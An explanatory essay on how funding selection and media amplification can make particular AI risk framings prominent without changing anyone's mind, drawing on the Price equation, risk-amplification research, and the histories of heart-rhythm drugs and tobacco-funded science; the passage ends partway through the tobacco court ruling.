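# How selection and amplification shape which AI risk framings dominate public discourse

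## What selection and amplification are, and which AI risk framings compete

Selection and amplification can make a view prominent in public debate without changing anyone's mind. Selection happens when funders, employers, event organisers or editors favour people who hold one view over people who hold rival views. Amplification happens when a newspaper, a platform or a famous person carries a statement to more people than its author could reach alone. Everyone involved can be sincere, meaning that they would say the same thing without pay or pressure.

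Both processes matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because the people who work on it disagree about what the danger is. Most of the public will never read a technical paper, and learns about the disagreement from people who were given grants, jobs, speaking slots or interviews. A gatekeeper is a person or body that decides who gets these.

A claim that some view gets too much attention needs a baseline, meaning the distribution of views in a defined group, such as AI researchers. Without one, people who say "we hear too much about X" usually mean that they disagree with X. People can also dispute which group to use, since machine-learning engineers, social scientists and voters give different baselines.

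### Four framings of AI risk

A framing presents AI risk in terms of one danger, one cause and one kind of remedy. Four framings compete for most of the public attention.

In the extinction framing, the main danger is advanced AI that escapes human control and kills or disempowers humanity. The framing's best-known proponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. The core claim in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its preferred policy is that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. The proposed remedy is an international prohibition. MIRI's governance team published a sample treaty in November 2025. The announcement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describes the treaty's main provisions as limits on the scale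 of AI training and restrictions on certain research.

People who hold the present-harms framing worry most about harms AI systems cause now, such as bias, surveillance, job loss, and misinformation. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, is a prominent example. Gebru and her co-authors want laws that force companies to disclose their training data and model designs and that hold them accountable for what their products do.

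In the security framing, the main danger is misuse by criminals or rival states, or falling behind a rival state. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He urged American laboratories to protect their secrets from Chinese espionage and argued for a government-led project to build the most powerful systems.

In the overstated-risk framing, AI is a manageable technology, and alarm or heavy regulation is the larger danger. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that companies should be free to build AI as fast as they can.

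People don't fit neatly into these categories. Aschenbrenner also writes at length about losing control of AI, and Andreessen's essay names Chinese dominance as the greatest risk. A person can doubt the extinction story without liking the industry. In September 2026, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, argued the extinction case for the news site Zeteo in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026). Zeteo's editor-in-chief introduced the essay as half of a pair, with "the other side" to follow the next day from Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic who doubts the end-of-humanity warnings. That pairing makes the likelihood of extinction the question in dispute. Pairing Gebru with Andreessen would have given readers a quite different argument between two equally sincere writers.

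### Deception, persuasion, selection and amplification

Suppose the extinction framing doubled its share of newspaper coverage in a year. There are at least four ways this could have come about.

- **Deception:** people who don't believe the view started to assert it, perhaps because talk of godlike machines makes a product sound impressive.
- **Persuasion:** people who had doubted the view heard an argument, or watched something happen, and came to believe it.
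- **Selection:** the same people believed the same things as before, but those who held this view got more of the grants, posts and interviews.
- **Amplification:** the same statements reached more readers.

Each explanation calls for different evidence. Investigators can test for deception by looking for private documents that contradict public statements, and for persuasion by asking the same people the same question some years apart. They can test for selection by comparing grants, hires or invitations with a baseline, and for amplification by tracking a single statement and counting the people it reached.

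The four also combine. A lie can persuade. When an editor quotes one scientist and not another, that is selection, and the newspaper's circulation then amplifies the quote. Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* provides a clear example of amplification. In an anniversary post named after the book, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount that Representative Brad Sherman held up the book in the chambers of Congress in January, which put it, unaltered, in front of people who had not gone looking for it.

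Arguments about influence tend to allege deception ("they're paid to say that"), and the accused, who know they are sincere, take their sincerity as a refutation of the whole complaint. The linguist and political critic Noam Chomsky answered this defence plainly in a 1996 BBC television interview. He was explaining why he thought the mainstream press served established power when the journalist Andrew Marr asked how he could know that Marr was censoring himself. Sinclair quotes the reply in *Uncovering the ignorance of the BBC's big beasts*, an article for the left-wing *Morning Star*. Chomsky said he was sure Marr believed everything he said, and added that "if you believe something different, you wouldn't be sitting where you're sitting."

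Chomsky's reply is a claim about the people who hire interviewers. He had already granted that Marr was honest, so Marr's honesty isn't evidence against it. To support the claim, which the reply only asserts, Chomsky would need to show that people with other beliefs applied for such jobs and failed to get them, or learned early not to apply. The argument is easy to abuse because anyone can make it against anyone who has a job.

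Chomsky's fuller theory, developed with the economist Edward Herman, includes more than selection. Dolan (1988), in *Consent as a Commodity*, a critical study of their book *Manufacturing Consent*, lists several of the "filters" they describe: media companies are large corporations with their own interests, they depend on advertisers, and their reporters rely on official sources. Herman and Chomsky add that journalists absorb the resulting consensus "largely without awareness", a process that differs from selection because it changes reporters' views. A newsroom full of reporters who had gradually lost their unorthodox views would look the same from outside as one that never hired a dissenter.

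Selection can also follow from a professional norm that nobody regards as political. Sinclair quotes Kevin Marsh, who edited BBC radio's *Today* programme from 2002 to 2006, on the protests against the Iraq war. Marsh said his journalists saw their subject as public policy, so they gave more thought to politicians and the military than to people with no power to make decisions. A norm like that can keep protesters off the air even if the journalists have no bias for or against the war.

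### A worked example

In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, 50 sincerely hold view A and 50 sincerely hold view B. Each normally writes one paper a year. Then a funder who finds A promising pays for assistants and time off teaching for the researchers who hold it, and each of them writes three. That year the field produces 150 papers for A and 50 for B, so A accounts for 75% of the papers even though the researchers are evenly divided.

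Editors now quote each A paper twice as often as each B paper, perhaps because A makes better headlines. If each B paper gets one mention, the press carries 300 mentions of A and 50 of B, so A gets about 86% of the mentions. A reader who assumes that coverage reflects how many researchers hold each view would conclude that six in seven hold A, when only half do.

So far only the visibility of each view has changed, but turnover can also change how many researchers hold it. If ten researchers leave each year, five from each camp, and ten newcomers adopt views in proportion to the papers in circulation, an average of 7.5 newcomers will hold A. Together with the 45 A-holders who remain, that makes 52.5 after one year, up from 50, even though nobody who held B has given it up.

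Two and a half points is a small difference, but it compounds if the funding gap persists. A-holders would then make up about 55% of the field after two years and 71% after ten, when A would get about 94% of press mentions. The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner use the term "industrial selection" for cases where an industry funds researchers whose existing methods already favour it. The arithmetic is the same when the funder is a charity or a government.

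The newcomers were arguably persuaded, since they had no earlier view and formed one by reading a literature that the funder had tilted. But the numbers would be the same without any persuasion if the newcomers arrived with settled opinions and departments hired in proportion to what looked like the mainstream.

### The Price equation

Biologists have a formula that separates selection from everything else that can shift an average. George Price, who had been a chemist on the Manhattan Project and then a science journalist, derived it for genetics and later extended it to any population at all. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it in this form, with z̄ for the average of z:

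Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is some trait of each member of a population, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one period to the next. Fitness, w, is how much each member contributes to the next population, scaled so that the average is 1. The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is positive when members with a high z contribute more than their share. E(w Δz), which Gardner calls the transmission term, is the average difference between members and their successors, weighted by fitness. When the trait is an opinion, the change in its popularity equals the part due to its holders multiplying faster than others plus the part due to people changing their minds.

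In the example of the 100 researchers, each A-holder has z = 1 and each B-holder has z = 0, so the average of z is the share who hold A. *The Price equation program* (2018) uses the same 0-or-1 labelling and notes that if no individual changes type, the transmission term is zero. Adding each researcher's 0.9 chance of staying to their share of the ten newcomers, which is proportional to output, gives 0.9 + 0.15 = 1.05 for an A-holder and 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95 for a B-holder. The covariance between this total and z is (0.5 × 1.05) − (0.5 × 1) = 0.025, which equals the 2.5 percentage points by which A's share grew.

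In the second case, there is no funder and both camps reproduce equally, but one B-holder in twenty reads a good paper and converts to A. The selection term is zero, the transmission term is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, and A again goes from 50% to 52.5%. A survey taken before and after would show the same result in both cases.

Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, used a simulation to show that different processes can produce the same trend. Each of 20 generations has 1,000 singers, and each learner picks up songs from five singers of the generation before. In one version, learners prefer singers with simple songs. In another, they choose teachers at random but forget some details, so each generation sings slightly simpler songs than the last. In a third, singers with complicated songs attract the most learners, but forgetting outweighs that preference.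 Songs become simpler in all three versions, and the graphs look almost identical, even though selection favored complicated songs in the third. A trend in expert opinion therefore can't show, on its own, that funders caused it. Opinion may even have moved against the funders' preference because the evidence was good. Distinguishing between these explanations requires following individuals.

Nettle cautions that although the transmission term usually drops out in biology because genes copy themselves faithfully, people almost never do. This applies to the worked example too. When a researcher joins an AI company and slowly comes to share their colleagues' outlook, that change belongs in the transmission term. Any real field will have plenty of such changes, so pure selection is a limiting case.

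Some critics think the equation is empty because it is an identity, true by definition, and predicts nothing. They compare it to the footballer's remark that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning football does need to be told this. The equation defines "selection" exactly. One consequence is that the selection term equals the slope of fitness on the trait multiplied by the variance of the trait, so selection can change a field only if its members disagree. Threefold funding moves an evenly split field by 2.5 points in a year, but it moves a field where only five researchers in 100 hold A by less than one point.

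### What prevalence says about truth

None of this settles whether A is true. What it changes is how much a listener can learn from hearing A a lot.

Suppose a listener thinks A is as likely to be true as false. Suppose also that a true view of this kind would become widely heard with probability 0.9, and a false one with probability 0.3, because editors and reviewers catch many errors. If the listener learns that A is widely heard, then by Bayes' rule the probability that A is true rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%, so popularity is evidence of truth in this case.

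Now suppose a gatekeeper likes A and would promote it whether or not it is true, so that A would be widely heard with probability 0.9 if true and 0.8 if false. Hearing A everywhere now moves the listener from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. This gives them almost no evidence for A, but it also gives them no reason to drop below 50%. Treating A as false because a rich foundation or a worried company promoted it is the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin instead of by the reasons for it.

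Repetition causes a related error, in which the listener counts one signal twice. Without the biased gatekeeper, two independent signals of the same strength would justify 90% confidence. But two newspapers that quote the same press release provide only one signal, so the listener should stay at 75%.

It is good advice to ignore popularity and read the arguments, and this mostly works on a question that people have debated in public for decades, because the main arguments on each side are easy to find. But the money that funds papers also funds the development of arguments. In the worked example, a diligent reader finds three A papers for every B paper, and A's supporters have answered more objections and run more experiments. B may look weak because it is wrong, or because fewer people had the time to strengthen its case.

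The 0.9 and the 0.8 have to be estimated, and partisans will predictably assume that a biased gatekeeper explains their opponents' success and an honest one explains their own. So it is worth collecting records of who actually funded, hired and quoted whom.

### The social amplification of risk

In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, risk researchers Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why hazards that experts rate as minor sometimes cause enormous public reactions. Their main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident devastated the plant's owner and led to stricter rules for the whole nuclear industry and greater public opposition to it.

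They borrowed the idea of a signal passing through a chain of transmitters. In the first stage, a risk event, such as an accident or a leaked report, sends out information, and "amplification stations" receive it, drop some parts, strengthen others and pass it on. The stations include the scientists who assess the risk, public agencies, news media, activist groups and circles of friends. In the second stage, people and institutions interpret what reached them and act on it, and their actions have "ripple effects" on others who had nothing to do with the original event. For example, when Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin cheese, French rivals were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, from every producer, then fell by over 25%.

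Kasperson and colleagues name four features of information that affect how much a risk is amplified: its volume, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is, and the symbols attached to it. They hold that a large volume of information can amplify a risk whether or not the information is accurate. Some events also have high "signal value" because people read them as a sign of worse to come. In one of their examples, regulators or company officials resign on grounds of conscience, and the public may take this to mean that managers are hiding something.

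Their "amplification" covers weakening, which they call attenuation, as well as strengthening. For example, the public of the 1980s took little interest in indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt, although all three were serious, well-documented hazards. The filtering can begin with experts. When the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed the pesticide ethylene dibromide in 1984, there was intense worry about food and groundwater. The agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that fumes from leaded petrol were also a significant source. Politicians and reporters therefore heard about tainted food and water from the start, but not about the fumes.

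Kasperson and colleagues reject the idea of a true risk that society then distorts, so "amplified" does not mean "exaggerated" in their work. They think public reaction sometimes corrects expert assessments that were too narrow. They said their framework was not yet a theory, and critics have since complained that it gives no clear test of whether amplification has occurred.

Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025) took up that complaint in *Media amplification under the floodlight*. Earlier studies mostly counted stories about one scare, such as swine flu, so they couldn't show whether its coverage was large relative to other news. Bryce and colleagues collected 271,854 articles about risks of every kind, published by 17 national US outlets between January 2000 and July 2021, and used software to sort them into topics. They then looked for days with abnormally heavy coverage. A story counted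 as a signal event if it had at least two such days within a month, with at least 15 articles on each.

Only 14 events qualified, including the Iraq war, Hurricane Katrina, the financial crisis and several phases of the COVID-19 pandemic. Together they accounted for about 3% of the articles. Most risk news is routine coverage of topics such as crime, sport injuries and lawsuits, and a view can appear in it steadily without any dramatic event.

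The study also contains rare measurements of crowding out, where attention to one risk reduces attention to another. As COVID-19 took over health reporting, the opioid crisis and women's health got less coverage. But total risk news rose by 72%, and stories about job security and schooling more than tripled because the pandemic affected both.

That bears on a common complaint that talk of extinction from AI displaces talk of its present harms. The data of Bryce and colleagues can't settle this, because they stop more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, leave out social media and include no test of what readers came to believe. But they do show that counting a rise in extinction stories isn't enough. A test would also have to count present-harms stories over the same months, and check whether those fell or coverage of AI simply grew.

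## Heart-rhythm drugs: how funding biased a field of honest researchers

A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system, and many survivors have extra heartbeats that come too early. By the late 1970s cardiologists knew that survivors with extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, and they had drugs, called antiarrhythmics, that suppressed the beats. Many concluded that the drugs would save lives. Doctors prescribed them widely in the 1980s, until a trial in 1989 found that two of the drugs were killing patients.

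Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, use this episode as their main example of industrial selection. They argue that drug companies changed what cardiologists as a group believed without corrupting any of them. Because nobody can directly check researchers' motives, Holman and Bruner also built a computer model in which researchers cannot respond to money, and the bias still appeared.

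### Two ways of judging a drug

The Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown, whose earlier work led to the defibrillator, proposed that suppressing extra heartbeats could prevent sudden death. But he warned in 1979 that the drugs could make a dangerous rhythm worse, and that the vast majority of patients with extra beats needed no treatment. The Harvard group graded patients by risk, treated only those at high risk, and judged a drug by how many patients died.

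Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle were more enthusiastic, and they were making their reputations with a different measure. They called a drug effective if it reduced the number of extra heartbeats. That number is a surrogate endpoint, an easy measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about. Researchers could get a result within days or weeks, whereas a study of deaths took years and cost far more.

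Both measures had respectable defenders, but their commercial consequences were very different. Lown's caution would have deprived manufacturers of nearly 85% of the patients they hoped to reach, according to *The Fundamental Antagonism* (Holman, 2015), a dissertation that covers the history in more detail. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) planned to approve the drug flecainide only for a narrow group, its maker, 3M, called this the "worst case scenario" in an internal memo. The company persuaded the agency to approve a wider use.

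Companies looking for academic partners went to people like Morganroth and Winkle. The manufacturers convened a conference on how the FDA should judge the drugs and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker argued that measuring deaths would be "unreasonably expensive". Another said that Lown's grading system was unsuitable for research, and Morganroth explained how to analyse data on extra beats. Researchers who disagreed sat in the audience, but none was given a talk. The FDA later accepted suppression of extra beats as evidence that a drug worked.

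Winkle lost his industry funding after he changed his mind about a drug called encainide. One of his patients on the drug developed a rapid heartbeat that resisted the standard treatments. Winkle went back through 140 other cases he had treated with it and found ten more serious incidents, some of them fatal. Three journals rejected his paper before the *American Heart Journal*, whose editor he knew, published it. Companies cancelled his contracts without attacking him in public, and he did no more research for industry.

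Morganroth's grants continued, and he published many papers, wrote textbooks and sat on FDA advisory panels. Holman describes critics as "not so much silenced as drowned out". By the middle of the decade, even researchers without industry money were judging drugs by how well they suppressed extra beats.

There is decent evidence that Morganroth meant what he said. Holman and Bruner point out that he recommended the same methods in 1986 as he had in 1978, before he worked with the companies. Several industry-funded researchers also took leading roles in the trial that discredited the drugs, which they would be unlikely to do if they were hiding something. The evidence is weaker for the field as a whole. Holman admits in the dissertation that it is often hard to tell whether working for industry shaped the views of FDA panel members or whether their existing views led to that work.

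### The CAST trial

A public body, the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, paid for the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). No company had much reason to run it, because doctors were already prescribing the drugs. A good result would have changed little, and a bad one would have ruined sales.

According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators recruited 2,309 people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. They first tried the drugs on everyone. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 patients (75%), and the investigators randomly assigned only these patients to stay on that drug or take a placebo. So by Morganroth's measure, the drug had already worked for every patient in the main comparison.

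After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), against 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). That is about one extra death for every 22 people treated. Non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, totaled 33 on the drugs and nine on placebo. The trial's safety board saw these figures on April 11, 1989, "to its surprise", according to the medical journal editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. The investigators stopped giving both drugs. Their final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), lists 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

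*The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) notes that the companies' records, which covered more than 3,000 patients, had shown no sign of the excess deaths. One likely reason is that people with damaged hearts often die even without the drugs. Before flecainide was approved, industry-funded experts reviewed the deaths of patients taking it and, by Holman's account, blamed the drug only when no other cause was apparent. Without a placebo group, nobody could see that too many patients were dying.

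The number of people the drugs killed outside the trial is much less certain. Holman and Bruner repeat an estimate of tens or even hundreds of thousands from the journalist Thomas Moore's book *Deadly Medicine*. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues tested that claim against national statistics in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide* (1997). Deaths from coronary disease fell steadily, from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985, before flecainide reached the market, to 103 in 1990. The death rate showed no bump when sales of the two drugs peaked, although an extra 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year would have produced one.

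Anderson had argued for wide use of the drugs, and Pratt had judged drugs by how well they suppressed extra beats, so both had earlier positions to defend. Their numbers are still strong evidence against the claim that the two new drugs caused deaths on that scale. They are weaker evidence against the highest estimates, which cover the whole class of drugs, including some that had been on sale for many years. The test measures departures from a trend, and a steady number of deaths from the older drugs would already be part of that trend.

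### Other influences in the same history

Selection was not the only source of bias. Holman reports that 3M got a single dosing trial published six times, under different lead authors. Another company recruited 191 doctors into studies with no control group and paid each a few thousand dollars. The company could learn almost nothing about the drug from these studies, but they got influential doctors used to prescribing it. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) retells a later account by Holman in which Morganroth's part in the conference looks less innocent. In that account, he used his position as chair to repeatedly block discussion of whether suppressing extra beats did any good, although critics in the room had asked for it.

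Leefmann calls the result "manufactured certainty" because the companies made a contested idea look settled. These tactics also reinforce each other. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) observes that a field full of favourable studies gives a company more to choose from when it decides which results to publicise. The history therefore can't show that selection alone would have been enough, but a model that leaves out everything else can.

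### A model with incorruptible researchers

Holman and Bruner think that industrial selection needs three conditions. Researchers must start with diverse views about method. The field must reward merit, so that people who produce more gain more influence. And an outside party must be able to give resources to some researchers but not others. Most sciences normally meet all three conditions.

Their model adapts one by the philosopher Kevin Zollman. Twenty researchers are trying to find out which of two treatments is better. Treatment A, which stands for leaving the patient alone, succeeds 50% of the time. Treatment B, the drug, succeeds 45% of the time. Nobody in the model knows these figures. Each round goes as follows:

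1. Each researcher tries whichever treatment they currently believe is better. The number of trials they run is their productivity, which starts somewhere between 50 and 100.
2. They look at their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.
3. With a probability of 2%, one researcher leaves. The replacement arrives with random beliefs and random productivity but copies the method of someone already in the field. A researcher who runs twice as many trials is twice as likely to be the one copied.

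Researchers testing the same drug may count different things as success, such as a patient surviving or having fewer extra heartbeats. The model represents each researcher's method as a pair of success rates. The rate for no treatment (A) is drawn from a normal distribution centred on 0.5, and the rate for the drug (B) from one centred on 0.45. The spread of these distributions, σ, measures how diverse the field's methods are. If σ is large, some researchers will have methods that make the drug look better than no treatment, so their results will be misleading even though they report them honestly.

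Then a company starts funding every researcher whose success rate for B exceeds 0.45 by more than a threshold T. In the main simulations T is 0.03, so anyone above 0.48 qualifies. The money adds F extra trials a round but doesn't change the researcher's beliefs or method.

If σ is 0.03, about 16% of researchers qualify, or roughly three in a group of 20. The average researcher runs 75 trials a round, so without funding those three would produce about 15% of the data. If F is 100, each runs 175 trials, and together they produce 525 of the group's 1,800 trials, or 29%. They also train about 29% of the newcomers, who inherit their methods and may qualify for funding in turn.

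In the simulations, even modest funding significantly lowered the chance that the researchers would settle on the better treatment, and more funding lowered it further. When σ was zero, the company had no effect, because every researcher's success rate for B was exactly 0.45 and nobody qualified for funding. Selection in general depends on differences in the same way, as the Price equation shows.

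Even without any company involved, the field found the better treatment less often when researchers' methods varied more, because colleagues accepted misleading results without question and newcomers copied the methods that produced them. This result was less expected, since many philosophers of science have argued that a community with many points of view is better at catching its own biases.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because philosophers who praise diversity usually assume that people with different views criticise each other. Holman and Bruner's researchers share results but never argue about methods. No one in the model can do what the CAST investigators did when they took patients who counted as successes by one method and checked them by the other. The model therefore describes a field where criticism has failed. Cardiology in the early 1980s was arguably such a field,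 since the critics attended the conference but had no chance to speak. It recovered because both camps accepted that a count of deaths would settle the matter. People who disagree about whether AI will cause human extinction can't run a comparable trial.

The model shows that selection could bias a field of honest and fairly rational people. Whether selection was the main cause in cardiology is a historical question, and its effects there are hard to separate from those of aggressive marketing.

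### Public money as a remedy

Holman and Bruner found that adding a funder with no commercial interest made the problem worse. They modeled this funder as a public agency that supports any researcher who runs more than 75 trials a round.

Productivity is initially spread evenly between 50 and 100, so half of all researchers pass the agency's test unaided. A company grant worth 20 trials lets anyone who started above 55 pass, so 90% of the company's researchers do. The agency has no preference between the treatments, but it rewards achievement that the company has partly paid for. Something like this may have happened in cardiology, where many of the industry-funded researchers also held grants from the National Institutes of Health.

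The second version of the agency ignored trials that a company had paid for. Half of the company's researchers then passed, the same proportion as everyone else, and the field found the better treatment significantly more often.

An agency can't discount industry-funded work, though, unless it knows which work that is. In *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) doubt that a real agency could find out. The agency in the model has this information, but real agencies depend on researchers to disclose their funding, and disclosure is patchy.

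*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that industrial selection is one of several ways in which companies shape what science finds out about social media and AI. It distinguishes selection from publishing only favorable findings, choosing study designs that are unlikely to detect harm, and paying for research that points to other causes. Three months later, the same team published figures suggesting that disclosure of industry ties in technology research is very patchy. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, worked with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Readers could have learned of a tie from the paper itself in only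 20% of cases.

Even the 49% is probably too low. The team compared journal editors' CVs with public records, which showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors. An agency that relied on such records to correct for industry support would miss a lot of it.

The same study suggests that technology companies do concentrate their support. The best-connected 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration, and papers with industry ties got about twice as much attention from other researchers, policymakers and the press as independent ones. These patterns could result from selection, from companies working with the best scientists, or from access to a platform's private data making papers more interesting, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

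### A company that has to learn whom to fund

The company in Holman and Bruner's model can also see every researcher's true success rate and fund accordingly, though real scientists don't know that rate even for their own work. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto suspected that this assumption was producing the result, so they built a model without it.

Their company starts out knowing nothing about any of the 100 scientists and learns by trial and error, using a standard technique called Q-learning. It keeps a score for each scientist. A welcome result from a scientist it has funded raises that scientist's score and makes the company more likely to fund them again, while an unwelcome result lowers the score. The company learns nothing about scientists it doesn't fund, so it makes half of its choices at random to avoid committing too early to someone who was lucky.

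They expected the bias to weaken, but over 400 rounds the company still disrupted the scientists' consensus. When methods were diverse enough, it pushed the field to the false conclusion. This version is closer to what happened to Winkle. The companies funded him while his results were good and stopped when they weren't, so they didn't need to know in advance what he would find.

The new model also makes generous assumptions. The company can afford to fund all 100 scientists at once, and it would presumably learn more slowly on a tighter budget. Each scientist's method stays fixed, so the bias comes entirely from who gets to run experiments, not from training newcomers. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto acknowledge that the model is far less complex than real science.

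They also tried adding a second funder that picks scientists at random, a remedy that doesn't require knowing who has taken industry money. With this funder in the field, the company could change the consensus only when methods were considerably more diverse. They suggest that real agencies should consider awarding some grants by lottery.

A separate model gives reason to doubt that this would be enough. In *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) simulated 100 laboratories that differed in how often they reported an effect that wasn't there. New laboratories copied the ones that published most, and careless laboratories published more because journals preferred positive results. When funding was based on publication record, the share of false findings rose sharply. A pure lottery slowed the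 deterioration, but the field eventually ended up just as badly off.

The two models give different results for lotteries because methods spread only in the 2019 model. They spread through hiring, and a grant lottery doesn't stop universities from hiring the most prolific applicants. In the 2023 model, correcting the mix of experiments is enough.

A lottery open only to laboratories with rigorous methods did work for Smaldino and colleagues, and most serious proposals for funding lotteries include a similar test of quality. In cardiology, however, the quality of the methods was in dispute. Someone would have had to decide whether suppressing extra beats was a sound measure of a drug, and in the early 1980s the obvious experts to ask were the ones at Morganroth's conference.

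## Tobacco: grants to sincere scientists and the selective use of their findings

In December 1953 the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met to decide how to respond to research linking smoking to cancer. A year earlier *Reader's Digest*, then the most widely circulated publication in the world, had run "Cancer by the Carton". Doctors in New York had since reported that mice painted with cigarette tar developed malignant tumours. The executives hired a public relations firm, Hill and Knowlton, and on January 4, 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. They said nobody had proved smoking caused lung cancer, and they promised to pay for independent research.

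Tobacco companies funded medical scientists for more than forty years through the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, and some of those scientists did outstanding work. A federal court later found that the companies were defrauding the public about smoking during the same period. Enough of the companies' internal documents have become public that historians can now tell the honest research from the fraud.

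### How the Council awarded grants

Harmon McAllister, the Council's last scientific director, described its procedures in 2005 in *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D.* This is the defence's account, since he was testifying for the companies and still working for the Council as a consultant.

Directors representing the cigarette manufacturers set the Council's budget each year, and the companies paid it. An advisory board of outside scientists judged the applications, about 100 in each round. By the 1990s, two members wrote a detailed review of each full application, the whole board discussed it, and everyone scored it by secret ballot. The scientific director then funded the applications with the best scores, with a few adjustments to balance fields. McAllister said this was very similar to how the National Institutes of Health awarded grants, except that for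 several years after 1978, lawyers reviewed some of the applications. He understood that these lawyers also represented one or more of the companies.

Nearly 1,200 scientists received grants from the Council and published about 6,400 articles acknowledging its support. More than half of those articles also credited government agencies or public health organisations. Seven grantees went on to win Nobel Prizes, including Harold Varmus, who studied how healthy cells become cancerous and later ran the National Institutes of Health. The list of grantees is hard to reconcile with SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research*, a wiki page hostile to the industry, which says most of the grants were intended to produce propaganda instead of genuine results.

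The scientists who took the money had a reasonable defence. Gordon Sato, a cell biologist on the advisory board, liked to tell a joke about an obstetrician whose dean scolds him for accepting money from a condom manufacturer. The obstetrician replies that a machine in his basement turns dirty money into clean money. According to *When Researchers Accept Funding From the Tobacco Industry*, Sato meant that how scientists use money matters, not where it comes from.

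*Science*'s *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* reported similar arguments from the 1990s. Defenders of the funding said it did no harm if it came without conditions and paid for good, peer-reviewed work. Critics answered that even independent researchers could help the industry claim that scientists still doubted that smoking was harmful. Both could be right, because the defenders were judging the quality of the research and the critics were objecting to how it could be used.

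### Why the companies paid for research on other causes

*Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes the Committee's support for Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who studied asbestos. Hueper's methods were sound, and he was right that asbestos causes lung cancer. But a tobacco spokesman could cite the finding whenever someone blamed cigarettes, and most listeners would not consider that both could cause the disease.

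An internal memo from 1972 shows that this approach was deliberate. In the extract on SourceWatch, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's public relations and lobbying arm, describes nearly twenty years of a "holding strategy" of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". He also discusses a campaign to persuade the public that other explanations were at least as likely, including that smokers differ from non-smokers in heredity and temperament, and that air pollution, viruses, food additives and hazards at work contribute to the same diseases.

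Those explanations overlap with what the Committee had been funding. Its first scientific director, the geneticist Clarence Cook Little, listed heredity first among its research areas in 1959, according to TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, a page by academics who monitor the industry. They say the Committee rarely supported research that might reveal a link between smoking and cancer. They point to *Golden Holocaust*, by the Stanford historian Robert Proctor, for a fuller history, which covers the research and the companies' selective publicity for it.

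McAllister's testimony complicates this a little. He said the Council funded smoke-inhalation experiments on animals, and that these became a large part of its programme in the 1970s. A fair test would compare the Council's grants, topic by topic, with those of a funder with no commercial interest, such as the National Cancer Institute.

Industrial selection worked through researchers' methods in the case of heart-rhythm drugs, but a tobacco company could fund people whose methods were faultless, because the choice of topic was enough. The company also benefited from research that had no bearing on rival causes, because the Frank Statement had called for more research and every new grant made the question look open. A lawyer for the cigarette company Brown & Williamson called the Council the "best and cheapest insurance the tobacco industry can buy."

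### What the court found

In 1999 the US government sued the cigarette manufacturers, the Council and the Tobacco Institute under a racketeering law that Congress had written mainly to fight organised crime. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the defendants had for about fifty years run a scheme to defraud smokers.

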